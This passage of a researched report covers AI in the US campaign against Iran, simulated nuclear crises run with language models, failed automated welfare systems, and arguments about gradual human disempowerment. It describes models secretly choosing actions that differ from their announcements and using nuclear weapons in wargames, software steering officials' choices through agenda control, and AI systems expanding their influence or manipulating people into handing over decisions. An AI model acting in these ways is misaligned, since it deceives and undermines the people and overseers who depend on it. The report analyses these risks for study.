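| 24 hours | About 1,000 | US military, reported by Manson |
| 4 days | More than 2,000 | Pentagon, reported by Newsbeast |
| After 3 weeks | 300 to 500 a day | CSIS, reported by Newsmax |
| 32 days | 11,000 | Trump administration, reported by Democracy Now! |
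| 38 days | More than 13,000 | White House, reported by Klare |

O'Connor counts the 13,000 over one month, but Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces the figure to a White House count covering 38 days. The longer period also fits better with the 11,000 that *The AI War on Iran* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reports by day 32, and with the daily pace in *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026). *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Newsbeast) quotes Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, who compared the first four days with the war against Islamic State, in which the US-led coalition took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes.

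Press reports often suggest that AI chose the first 1,000 targets, a claim that goes back to the *Washington Post*. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays the *Post*'s report, says the military "leveraged" AI to strike 1,000 targets in a day. According to The Decoder, the *Post*'s sources said the software had suggested "hundreds" of targets and ranked them. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* refers to 1,000 targets "selected and sorted" in the first week, which changes both the claim and the period. Defense One (2026) also corrects accounts that put Claude at the centre of operational decisions, since Claude is one part of the larger Maven system.

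Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, but that isn't how long anyone took to approve a strike, because several teams can work at once and planners can choose targets long before a war. Palantir's chief technology officer, describing his own company's product, told Bloomberg in remarks replayed by Democracy Now! that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he said, half as many targets had taken 50 to 100 people six months. CSIS cites a different comparison, in which about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. The two 2003 baselines, 50 to 100 people and more than 2,000, are too far apart to describe the same work.

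The US military has published goals and general assurances about speed, but not how long approvals take. Newsbeast reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that runs part of Maven, described the aim as 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to accept or reject a target. If 20 people made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing intelligence was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

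Captain Timothy Hawkins, spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Bloomberg that AI tools help people make "smarter decisions faster" but do not make targeting decisions. He also said that commanders select targets through a rigorous legal process (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). His account establishes who has formal authority, but not how much an officer with a ranked list and a short deadline can find out about the next target.

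Faster software has sometimes given people more time to decide. The Washington Institute quotes the head of US Air Force special operations as saying that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery up to half an hour sooner can choose another route.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Reports put the number of people killed at between 156 and 175, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, although it had become a school long before. Klare writes that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he calls AI's part in the strike unclear. US officials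 told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed human error. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026.

If the map was the cause, the military had years to correct it, and the error could have happened without fast software. The number of targets could still have made the error deadlier, because a planner with only a few dozen has more chance to compare each one with recent images. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thought checking the results afterwards was more important than whether a person or a machine had made the decision. If the military takes nine months to explain one strike, the explanation comes too late to prevent the same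 error in the next 12,000 strikes.

In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced the software, but that alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

The war as a whole supports the distinction between tactical and political speed. President Trump ordered the attack, and no machine's speed forced him to. According to O'Connor, the head of Central Command was telling Washington by July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet the war was still going on in November. Feldstein thinks leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for progress towards victory. That mistake is a failure of political judgement, and the leaders had months to reconsider.

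### Rules and contracts

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems from this review because they defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This exemption applies only if an operator supervises the system and it defends a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as missiles.

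In 2026 the Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Manson, Anthropic's chief executive supported other lethal operations but was alarmed by the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons before it was reliable. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, and the results were mixed when CSIS described the case. Elected governments can fairly object to a company deciding how they may fight, but "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets.

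The dispute also bears on whether governments can stop using an AI system. The military kept using Claude in Iran after the ban, and Responsible Statecraft cites reports that it would continue until it had a replacement. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and that adding others to classified networks took a lot of work. This shows that switching suppliers is slow, which is a milder problem than being unable to stop. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had already agreed to supply models for those networks.

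Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. None of these statements comes with inspections, and a promise about the final decision does not cover the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

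No treaty specifically bans or limits autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for further talks, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A separate group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state that wants such weapons can hold up an agreement. A commentary in War on the Rocks urges defence ministries to act before groups of cooperating AI agents enter chains of command.

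### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models give some idea of the advice a leader might get from AI. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state, shuffled the options and sometimes added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

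Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised this rate significantly for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

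The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and to 24 per cent it gave a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Officials who consulted a model once during an alarm would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. They could ask five times with little delay, but the answers could all agree and still be wrong.

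In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Across 329 turns, no model made a concession. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

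Twelve of the games had a deadline, and this changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. It used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its open-ended games and in all of the ones with a deadline. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, but only because the simulation randomly made some moves more extreme than the player had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war once.

The deadline in Payne's games was a final turn, not a number of seconds, so the result isn't evidence about fast decisions. Under that deadline, waiting meant defeat for a losing player. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, which makes the deadline's effect hard to isolate. GPT-5.2 played only eight games with deadlines.

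GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, yet the results differed sharply. The length of Payne's games, which averaged nearly 16 turns, could explain part of the gap. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games, less than half of GPT-5.2's actual rate. The setting probably explains much of the rest. Payne's models faced an opponent who could beat them, while those in the benchmark answered a single question and could not negotiate or ask for more information. A model that passes a test of single questions could therefore behave very differently in a long crisis.

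Neither experiment compared the models with people in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. None of these studies tested whether a leader with six minutes to decide would follow a model's advice or doubt it, as Petrov doubted the satellite warning.

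## What has happened when governments let software decide?

Governments let software make decisions about people's lives well before AI agents existed. In the 2010s, Australia, the Netherlands and the US states of Michigan and Arkansas used software to help decide who owed money, who had committed fraud, or how much care a disabled person needed. No enemy was forcing them to act quickly, and nobody needed an answer within seconds. All four systems harmed people, and courts, auditors or official inquiries later established much of what had gone wrong.

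### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, popularly called "Robodebt", to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The government had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely. Robodebt largely dropped this review. Software calculated a debt, and the recipient had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

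The software took a person's annual income from the tax office and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then claimed a benefit from January to June and correctly reported no income. The software would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. An expert who examined the method for the Royal Commission, the official inquiry into the scheme, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it treated people as if they had stable earnings all year, which many students and part-time workers don't have.

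An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to review 433,000 people's files. The method was unlawful, so an error rate would mean little, although some of these people may have owed something on a proper calculation.

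Lawyers in the social services department advised in December 2014, before the first pilot, that debts calculated this way might not be lawful. By the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, but the government carried on for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals ruled against income averaging many times in that period. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

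One weakness of relying on appeals instead of checking every decision is that appeals can correct thousands of errors without fixing the cause, unless someone with power over the system has to read the results. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended such an arrangement, in which staff would identify tribunal cases that raised significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

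In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court found the practice unlawful. The government cancelled the debts in 2020 and reached a settlement that The New Daily (2023) puts at A$1.2 billion. In 2025, ten years after the first pilot, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. According to a US appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire when their records did not match, and treated not answering within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. It also spread a worker's income evenly over three months, the same mistake as Robodebt's on a smaller scale.

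Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007. Someone who had stopped claiming years earlier might easily miss the questionnaire. Some of those wrongly accused faced criminal charges.

The most quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system flagged as fraud (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency first acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations. It then reviewed about 28,000 more findings in which people had played some part, and the error rate was lower but still significant. The Ford School (2024), the University of Michigan's public policy school, now puts the total number of false accusations at about 40,000. If that total and the 53,633 cover the same cases, about three-quarters of the findings were wrong.

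A similar figure of 92 per cent, in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), is less reliable because it is based only on fraud findings that were appealed, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The state auditor found that only 8 per cent of those findings were upheld.

People could have reviewed MiDAS's fraud findings. It made 53,633 of them in 22 months, or about 110 per working day. If each review took an hour, 14 people could have done them all, and if each took a full day, the agency would have needed about 110 people. The agency chose not to pay anyone to do this. Michigan is therefore poor evidence that software decides too fast for people to check.

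The appeals system was less able to adjust. FOX 17 (2016), a local broadcaster, reports that the backlog of benefit appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Many of the accused could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. Software that issues decisions faster also sends cases to the courts faster, so an agency that removes its own checks and relies on appeals may overload the courts too.

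The state eventually agreed to a $20 million settlement, for which the people affected had waited nearly nine years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to account for it afterwards. The tax office and the courts read the law to mean that a parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Politico's *Netherlands* (2022) reports that the authorities pushed tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, into poverty.

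The tax office used two tools that press accounts often treat as one. According to the University of Antwerp, a risk-detection tool found mistakes in claims, and a machine-learning tool scored claims so that officials could choose which to audit. The first was extremely accurate, but because the law tolerated no mistakes, its use produced the first large group of victims. Officials reclaimed between €27,500 and €30,000 from parents on average and refused to let them pay in instalments. Making that tool more accurate would only have led officials to ruin more families. In this case, the law and its enforcement caused the gap between what the state did and what people wanted.

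Politico, like many news outlets, says the Dutch authorities used a "self-learning algorithm" to create risk profiles. The AI Incident Database traces the phrase to a report by the Dutch data protection authority, which used it for the scoring model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines self-learning algorithms as algorithms that learn from experience and change how they work without people programming the changes. That definition may fit the scoring model, but it doesn't fit a rule that checks for a missing document. Politico's example is a mother who received her repayment letter in 2012, but Amnesty dates the scoring model to 2013, so the model could not have singled her out. Robodebt and MiDAS don't fit the definition either, because they compared records and divided incomes as people had programmed them to.

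The scoring model also had human reviewers, officials who checked the claims with the highest risk scores. According to the AI Incident Database, the model systematically gave high scores to certain claims by parents with dual nationality, and officials hastily marked them as fraudulent. Amnesty found that these officials were given no reason for a high score. This left them little to test the score against.

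A lawyer at the tax office wrote in March 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised the office publicly that August. Journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and in October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

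The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons pointed out that the fine was paid with taxpayers' money and went back into the government budget. Knight Capital had lost its own money. Another fine, of €3.7 million, is often confused with this one but was for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. DutchNews.nl (2022) notes that only some of the parents were on it.

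A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed several parts of government rather than a single tool. According to BTW Media's summary, the inquiry found that politicians had demanded tough enforcement, the law gave agencies little discretion, officials treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and courts upheld the harsh results. Anyone checking decisions at one of these points would have faced pressure from the others.

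### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help people with severe physical disabilities wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state began to rely on an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a set number of hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, which would leave them without enough care.

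A nurse was still involved in the questionnaire but could no longer add hours for a need the form missed. The lawsuits also revealed mistakes in the software. For example, it handled cerebral palsy wrongly, and the state learned this only because a legal-aid lawyer kept asking how the calculation worked.

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected the people who had sued. A lower court struck down the rule in May 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice. That ruling forced the state to stop, but did not decide whether an algorithm should set care hours. With proper notice, the state could have used the same algorithm to make the same cuts.

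### How long did it take to stop them?

The times in the table run from an early public warning with a clear date. Somebody had probably complained earlier in every case, so the times are minimums.

| System | Early public warning | What stopped it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | December 2016: heavy public criticism | November 2019: government stops raising debts on averaged income alone | 35 months |
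| Dutch childcare benefits | August 2017: ombudsman's report | October 2019: court ends all-or-nothing repayment | 26 months |
| Arkansas home care | January 2017: recipients sue in state court | May 2018: court strikes down the rule | 16 months |
| Michigan's MiDAS | April 2015: appeals backlog peaks | August 2015: fully automatic fraud findings end | 4 months |

Counting from the first internal legal warning would raise the Australian figure to 59 months and the Dutch figure to 31. Michigan looks quick only because its count starts late. MiDAS had been running for 18 months when the backlog peaked.

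Slowing the Robodebt software would hardly have helped. If a computer had taken a day over each letter, the letters would have been just as wrong, and it could have worked on thousands at once. The harm grew because one bad rule was applied to so many people and officials did not act on complaints. Knight Capital's staff saw their problem immediately but did not understand it, whereas Australian officials had a written explanation of the legal problem before the scheme began. Nearly all the time lost in Australia therefore went on deciding to stop.

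These cases are weak support for the claim that governments lose effective control of their software. Officials chose the systems, defended them and could have switched them off at any time. It was the recipients who lost control, which is closer to Dubarle's fear of an overpowering state than to Wiener's fear of a machine too fast for its owner to control. All four governments also stopped using their systems, which counts against the premise that governments cannot take back decisions once they have delegated them. But each had automated only one task and could still fall back on the rest of the department.

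Someone who worries about AI can reasonably reply that these systems were easy to challenge. Robodebt took years to end, even though a lawyer can explain its rule to a judge in two sentences. If a language model refuses claims for reasons that vary from one file to the next, there may be no single rule to challenge in court, and it may be impossible to show that 400,000 refusals share a fault. The four cases can't tell us whether this would happen, because none of the systems worked that way.

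These cases are also an unusual sample, because governments don't hold public inquiries into software that works. Tax offices have calculated millions of bills automatically for decades without anything like Robodebt. Some failures may never lead to an inquiry either, such as when a system wrongly refuses people who don't complain. The cases show how badly government software can fail and how long the failure can last, but not how often it happens.

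### Half of a government in two years

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, quotes him as saying that the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government would judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopted the change.

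The UAE's leaders wanted to be first in the world, but no rival was forcing them to move this fast. They set the deadline themselves and gave their ministers a personal reason to meet it. A minister who holds back a system because it makes too many mistakes might look slow. This pressure came from within the government, whereas supporters of the delegation premise usually expect competition to push governments into handing over decisions.

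Officials have since described the plan more cautiously. The minister in charge of it, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said in May that AI does not replace people, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that officials held a workshop in August under the principle "human leads, AI enables". That principle would cover both an official who uses an agent to look up a regulation and one who approves 500 finished decisions a day without opening them.

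Press coverage has not made the plan much clearer. When the Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) called it a strategy for "assistive AI". Two days later, the same newspaper's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) said the technology would manage government processes "with little human intervention". The difference may be only one of translation, but the two articles would give readers very different ideas of the planned government.

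The systems that the government has described in any detail mostly help its staff. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) lists the first four agents, launched in May. One supports procurement teams, one checks data for tax audits, one finds information for customer-service staff, and one helps technicians run IT systems. Al Gergawi's ministry was using about 140 AI assistants at the time. By September, the government had trained staff, surveyed services and chosen priorities in the first phase of the wider project, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The projects that ministries had proposed were still to come.

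The November strategy came with a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. The Cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for government services in their own words from March 2027, starting with services such as work permits and passports. An assistant that refused a passport application, as well as filling it in, would be making a decision. The announcements from April to November do not identify any class of decisions that agents will make with no official involved.

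In September, UAE ministers approved a system of 32 AI advisers to the Cabinet, which analyse policies and laws, assess their effects and make recommendations (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages*, 2026). Ministers have the authority to ignore the advisers, but they have limited time to read, and 32 advisers working day and night can easily produce more analysis than a cabinet can study. A minister who reads only the recommendation is in much the same position as the benefits reviewer with 36 seconds.

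The plan's targets will make it hard to tell how much decision-making has moved from people to software. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the main ones: agents supporting half of operations, services and procedures, a cut of at least 50 per cent in the time operations take, and a 90 per cent improvement in the quality and accuracy of government work. Some services handle far more cases than others, so half of all services is not the same as half of all decisions. A ministry could meet the first target by automating dozens of rarely used forms, or it could automate more than half of its decisions through one service that handles most of its cases.

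The accuracy target also needs interpretation, because a process that is already right 95 per cent of the time cannot become 90 per cent more accurate. Its errors could, however, fall by 90 per cent, from five in a hundred to one in two hundred. The announced targets do not cover appeals or how quickly an agency must correct a wrong refusal, although those figures would have revealed Robodebt's errors.

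### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his government, responsible for public procurement. According to *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), a report by the Hungarian news site 444, he said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella "step by step" and that procurement would become entirely free of corruption. Many news outlets reported that a country had appointed an AI minister. If this were literally true, it would be the clearest case of a government handing power to a machine.

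That has not happened so far. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama later said his government was not delegating responsibility for governing or for final decisions, and that Diella's job was to process data and give very quick answers. Almost a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told reporters that the project was "still in development" and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, from the Uruguayan newspaper also named El País. Diella has no staff, budget or building, and none of these reports describes a contract it has awarded.

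In practice, Diella is used as a chatbot on the government's website. According to a government video described in 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it has had more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 stamped documents, or about one document for every 19 interactions. These are the government's own figures, and most of the interactions may have been simple questions.

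In late 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also promised that losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand, and acknowledged that this differed from the original idea. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes AI that will analyse risks, prepare documents and keep a file on each business. Even if an official signs the award, a risk score can still influence who wins a contract, much as risk scores influenced decisions about Dutch parents' childcare benefits.

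The opposition has asked whom the police would arrest if Diella contributed to a fraud, and has taken the question of legal responsibility to the Constitutional Court. The people who control the system are a more immediate concern. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, but courts have not yet convicted anyone, and there is no sign that anybody used Diella to do it. Still, whoever controls a procurement system's data and settings could favour a bidder while the government tells the public that a machine with no personal ties made the choice.

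### What the US inventories count

The United States publishes more detail than either of those countries. Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI each year, and the updated list for 2024 had more than 2,100 entries. Agencies marked 351 of them, about one in six, as affecting people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

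Many of the entries are tools that assist staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, uses a model to find patients at high risk of suicide, and clinicians then decide what help to offer. If the model misses someone, a clinician can still notice, though perhaps later than if nobody had been relying on the model.

The inventories do not show how much of government is run by AI. One entry may cover a tool that five analysts use or a system that screens millions of travellers. Some entries are labelled as affecting people's rights, but the label does not show whether a person makes the final decision. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Defense Department does not publish its individual uses. The number of entries can also double because agencies have become better at counting their uses of AI.

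The federal definition of AI creates another gap because it excludes software that only follows fixed rules written by people. An American version of Robodebt would not need to be on the list, since it would only divide a year's income by 26 and send out letters.

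## Could people lose control of government by delegating it step by step?

Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arkansas could fall back on human staff when they stopped their systems, but a government that had handed most of its work to AI might not be able to. In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states could reach that point through many small changes, without any AI system trying to seize power.

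### Why a state might need its citizens less

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence the state partly through explicit controls, such as voting, and partly because the state cannot work without them. It needs people to pay taxes, officials and police officers to carry out its orders, and most of the public to obey the law willingly. A government that treats people badly risks strikes, resignations and unpaid taxes, so it has a reason to serve them even between elections.

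AI could remove much of that reason. If software runs the tax office, a strike by tax officials would not stop tax collection. If AI produces most of the country's income, the government loses less when workers are poor or angry. People would still vote and go to court, but a government that ignored them would have less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss of human influence in one area to spread to others, because economic power influences politics and culture, which also influence the economy. They think the loss could become effectively irreversible.

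Pensioners are a possible counterexample to this argument. Most no longer work, yet many democratic governments protect pensions carefully because pensioners vote. Supporters of the argument could reply that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old, and that human officials still carry out the results of elections. Votes would have to protect people with much less help if nearly everyone had stopped working and software did the officials' work, a situation no country has been in.

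Rentier states already need little from their citizens because they get most of their income from oil or another natural resource. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that these states have little incentive to look after their people, and that a state living on taxes from AI would have the same problem. The paper claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and whose governments spend heavily on their citizens.

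Saudis and Omanis have little say in who rules them, so the comparison is better evidence for a loss of political influence than for a loss of income. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, and most rich countries would start out more like Norway.

The paper proposes that governments start taxing the use of AI before they lose interest in their citizens. The tax could pay for generous benefits. But the government would then depend on money from AI, and the paper blames that dependence for the problem.

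### Where speed matters, and where it doesn't

A government might take people out of a process to make it faster. Suppose a building permit takes 20 days, including two for an official's review. If software cuts the other 18 days to a few minutes, the review accounts for nearly all the remaining delay, although the official works as fast as before. A manager who wants faster permits will then consider shortening or removing the review.

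High volume can have the same effect. Suppose campaigners use AI to write 50,000 different comments on a proposed regulation. An official who spent three minutes on each would need more than 60 working weeks to read them all. The agency will probably have software summarise them, and officials will then learn about public opinion only from the summary.

The argument about taxes and labour doesn't depend on speed. A system that took a month to draft a budget could replace treasury officials if its budgets were better or it cost much less than they did, and the officials would still lose their influence.

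The argument from inferiority, which Grace and colleagues set out for AI Impacts, is more general. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people give them most decisions where competence matters. The systems are also good enough at manipulating the situation that they can take decisions nobody meant to give them. People therefore lose control of the future, and the future turns out badly by human standards. Grace and colleagues list quality of thought, cheapness and speed as kinds of superiority that might each support the argument.

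In government, competence is only one reason for letting someone make a decision. Courts use juries of ordinary people, and voters may prefer a candidate who shares their values to a better-qualified rival. A country could accept somewhat worse decisions in order to make them itself.

People would also struggle to judge whether they could trust the AI systems they relied on. Grace and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults would apply, and the child could hardly tell from an interview who was loyal and who only sounded reasonable. Voters and ministers are better placed than the child, since they can compare several advisers and check past advice against results. But when results take 20 years to appear, as with a pension reform, they come too late to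 help people choose an adviser.

### Why would governments keep delegating?

The usual explanation is that competition pushes people to keep delegating. *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the first people to delegate to AI benefit. Politicians with AI advisers win elections, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's directors overrule their AI system and the share price collapses. Officials find that they don't understand the software behind key services well enough to change it. People notice only then that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

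This pressure is stronger in some parts of government than in others. An army that decides too slowly may lose a war, and a party that campaigns badly may lose office. A passport office has no rival to take its customers. Its managers may still delegate to save money or please ministers, as in the UAE, where leaders set their own deadline. But a government that delegates for those reasons can stop without losing anything to a competitor.

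The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the mismatch between measures and goals in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, and thought this could cause a slow catastrophe, which he called "going out with a whimper". Suppose a police force tells an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system could lower the number by helping officers prevent burglaries, or by making the reporting form so tedious that victims give up.

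Governments pursued bad targets long before AI, and they have ways of catching the problem. For example, a survey asking people whether they have been burgled would reveal that a tedious form was keeping them from reporting burglaries. Christiano's argument is stronger where nobody has an independent measure, or where the software pursuing the target also produces the survey.

In the other part of his account, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Even without such patterns, a government could drift away from what people want by relying on bad measures of it.

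### A committee that keeps its votes

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, a US research organisation, propose a way to measure how much decision-making power people have lost. Their model uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, 2026).

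The model is about coalitions, which can be any group of decision-makers. The usual definition in social choice theory is:

*A coalition is decisive for option x over option y if the whole group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever everyone else prefers.*

A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

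They identify three ways AI can reduce people's power. In human disenfranchisement, organisations automate decisions that people used to make. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. In agenda control, AI systems influence which options people see.

Suppose five officials on a housing committee decide by majority vote. The table shows what each mechanism could do to the committee's minimal coalitions.

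| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Disenfranchisement: the ministry automates two officials' work and removes their seats | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI enfranchisement: four AI systems join the five officials | 5 of 9 | 126 | 1 |
| Agenda control: software chooses the options for the five officials | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |

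After disenfranchisement, fewer people make decisions, but people still make all of them. When the four AI systems join, the officials can win without an AI vote only if all five agree. If the systems are copies of one model and always vote together, they need only one official's vote to win.

Agenda control does not change the committee's votes. Suppose the committee can repair old flats, build new ones or pay rent support. Two officials prefer repairs, then new flats, then rent support. Two others prefer new flats, then rent support, then repairs. The fifth prefers rent support, then repairs, then new flats.

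If the software shows the officials only two of the options, repairs beat new flats by three votes to two, new flats beat rent support by four to one, and rent support beats repairs by three to two. The software can therefore get any of the three results by choosing which option to leave out. Every official still votes freely, and the minutes record a real majority each time.

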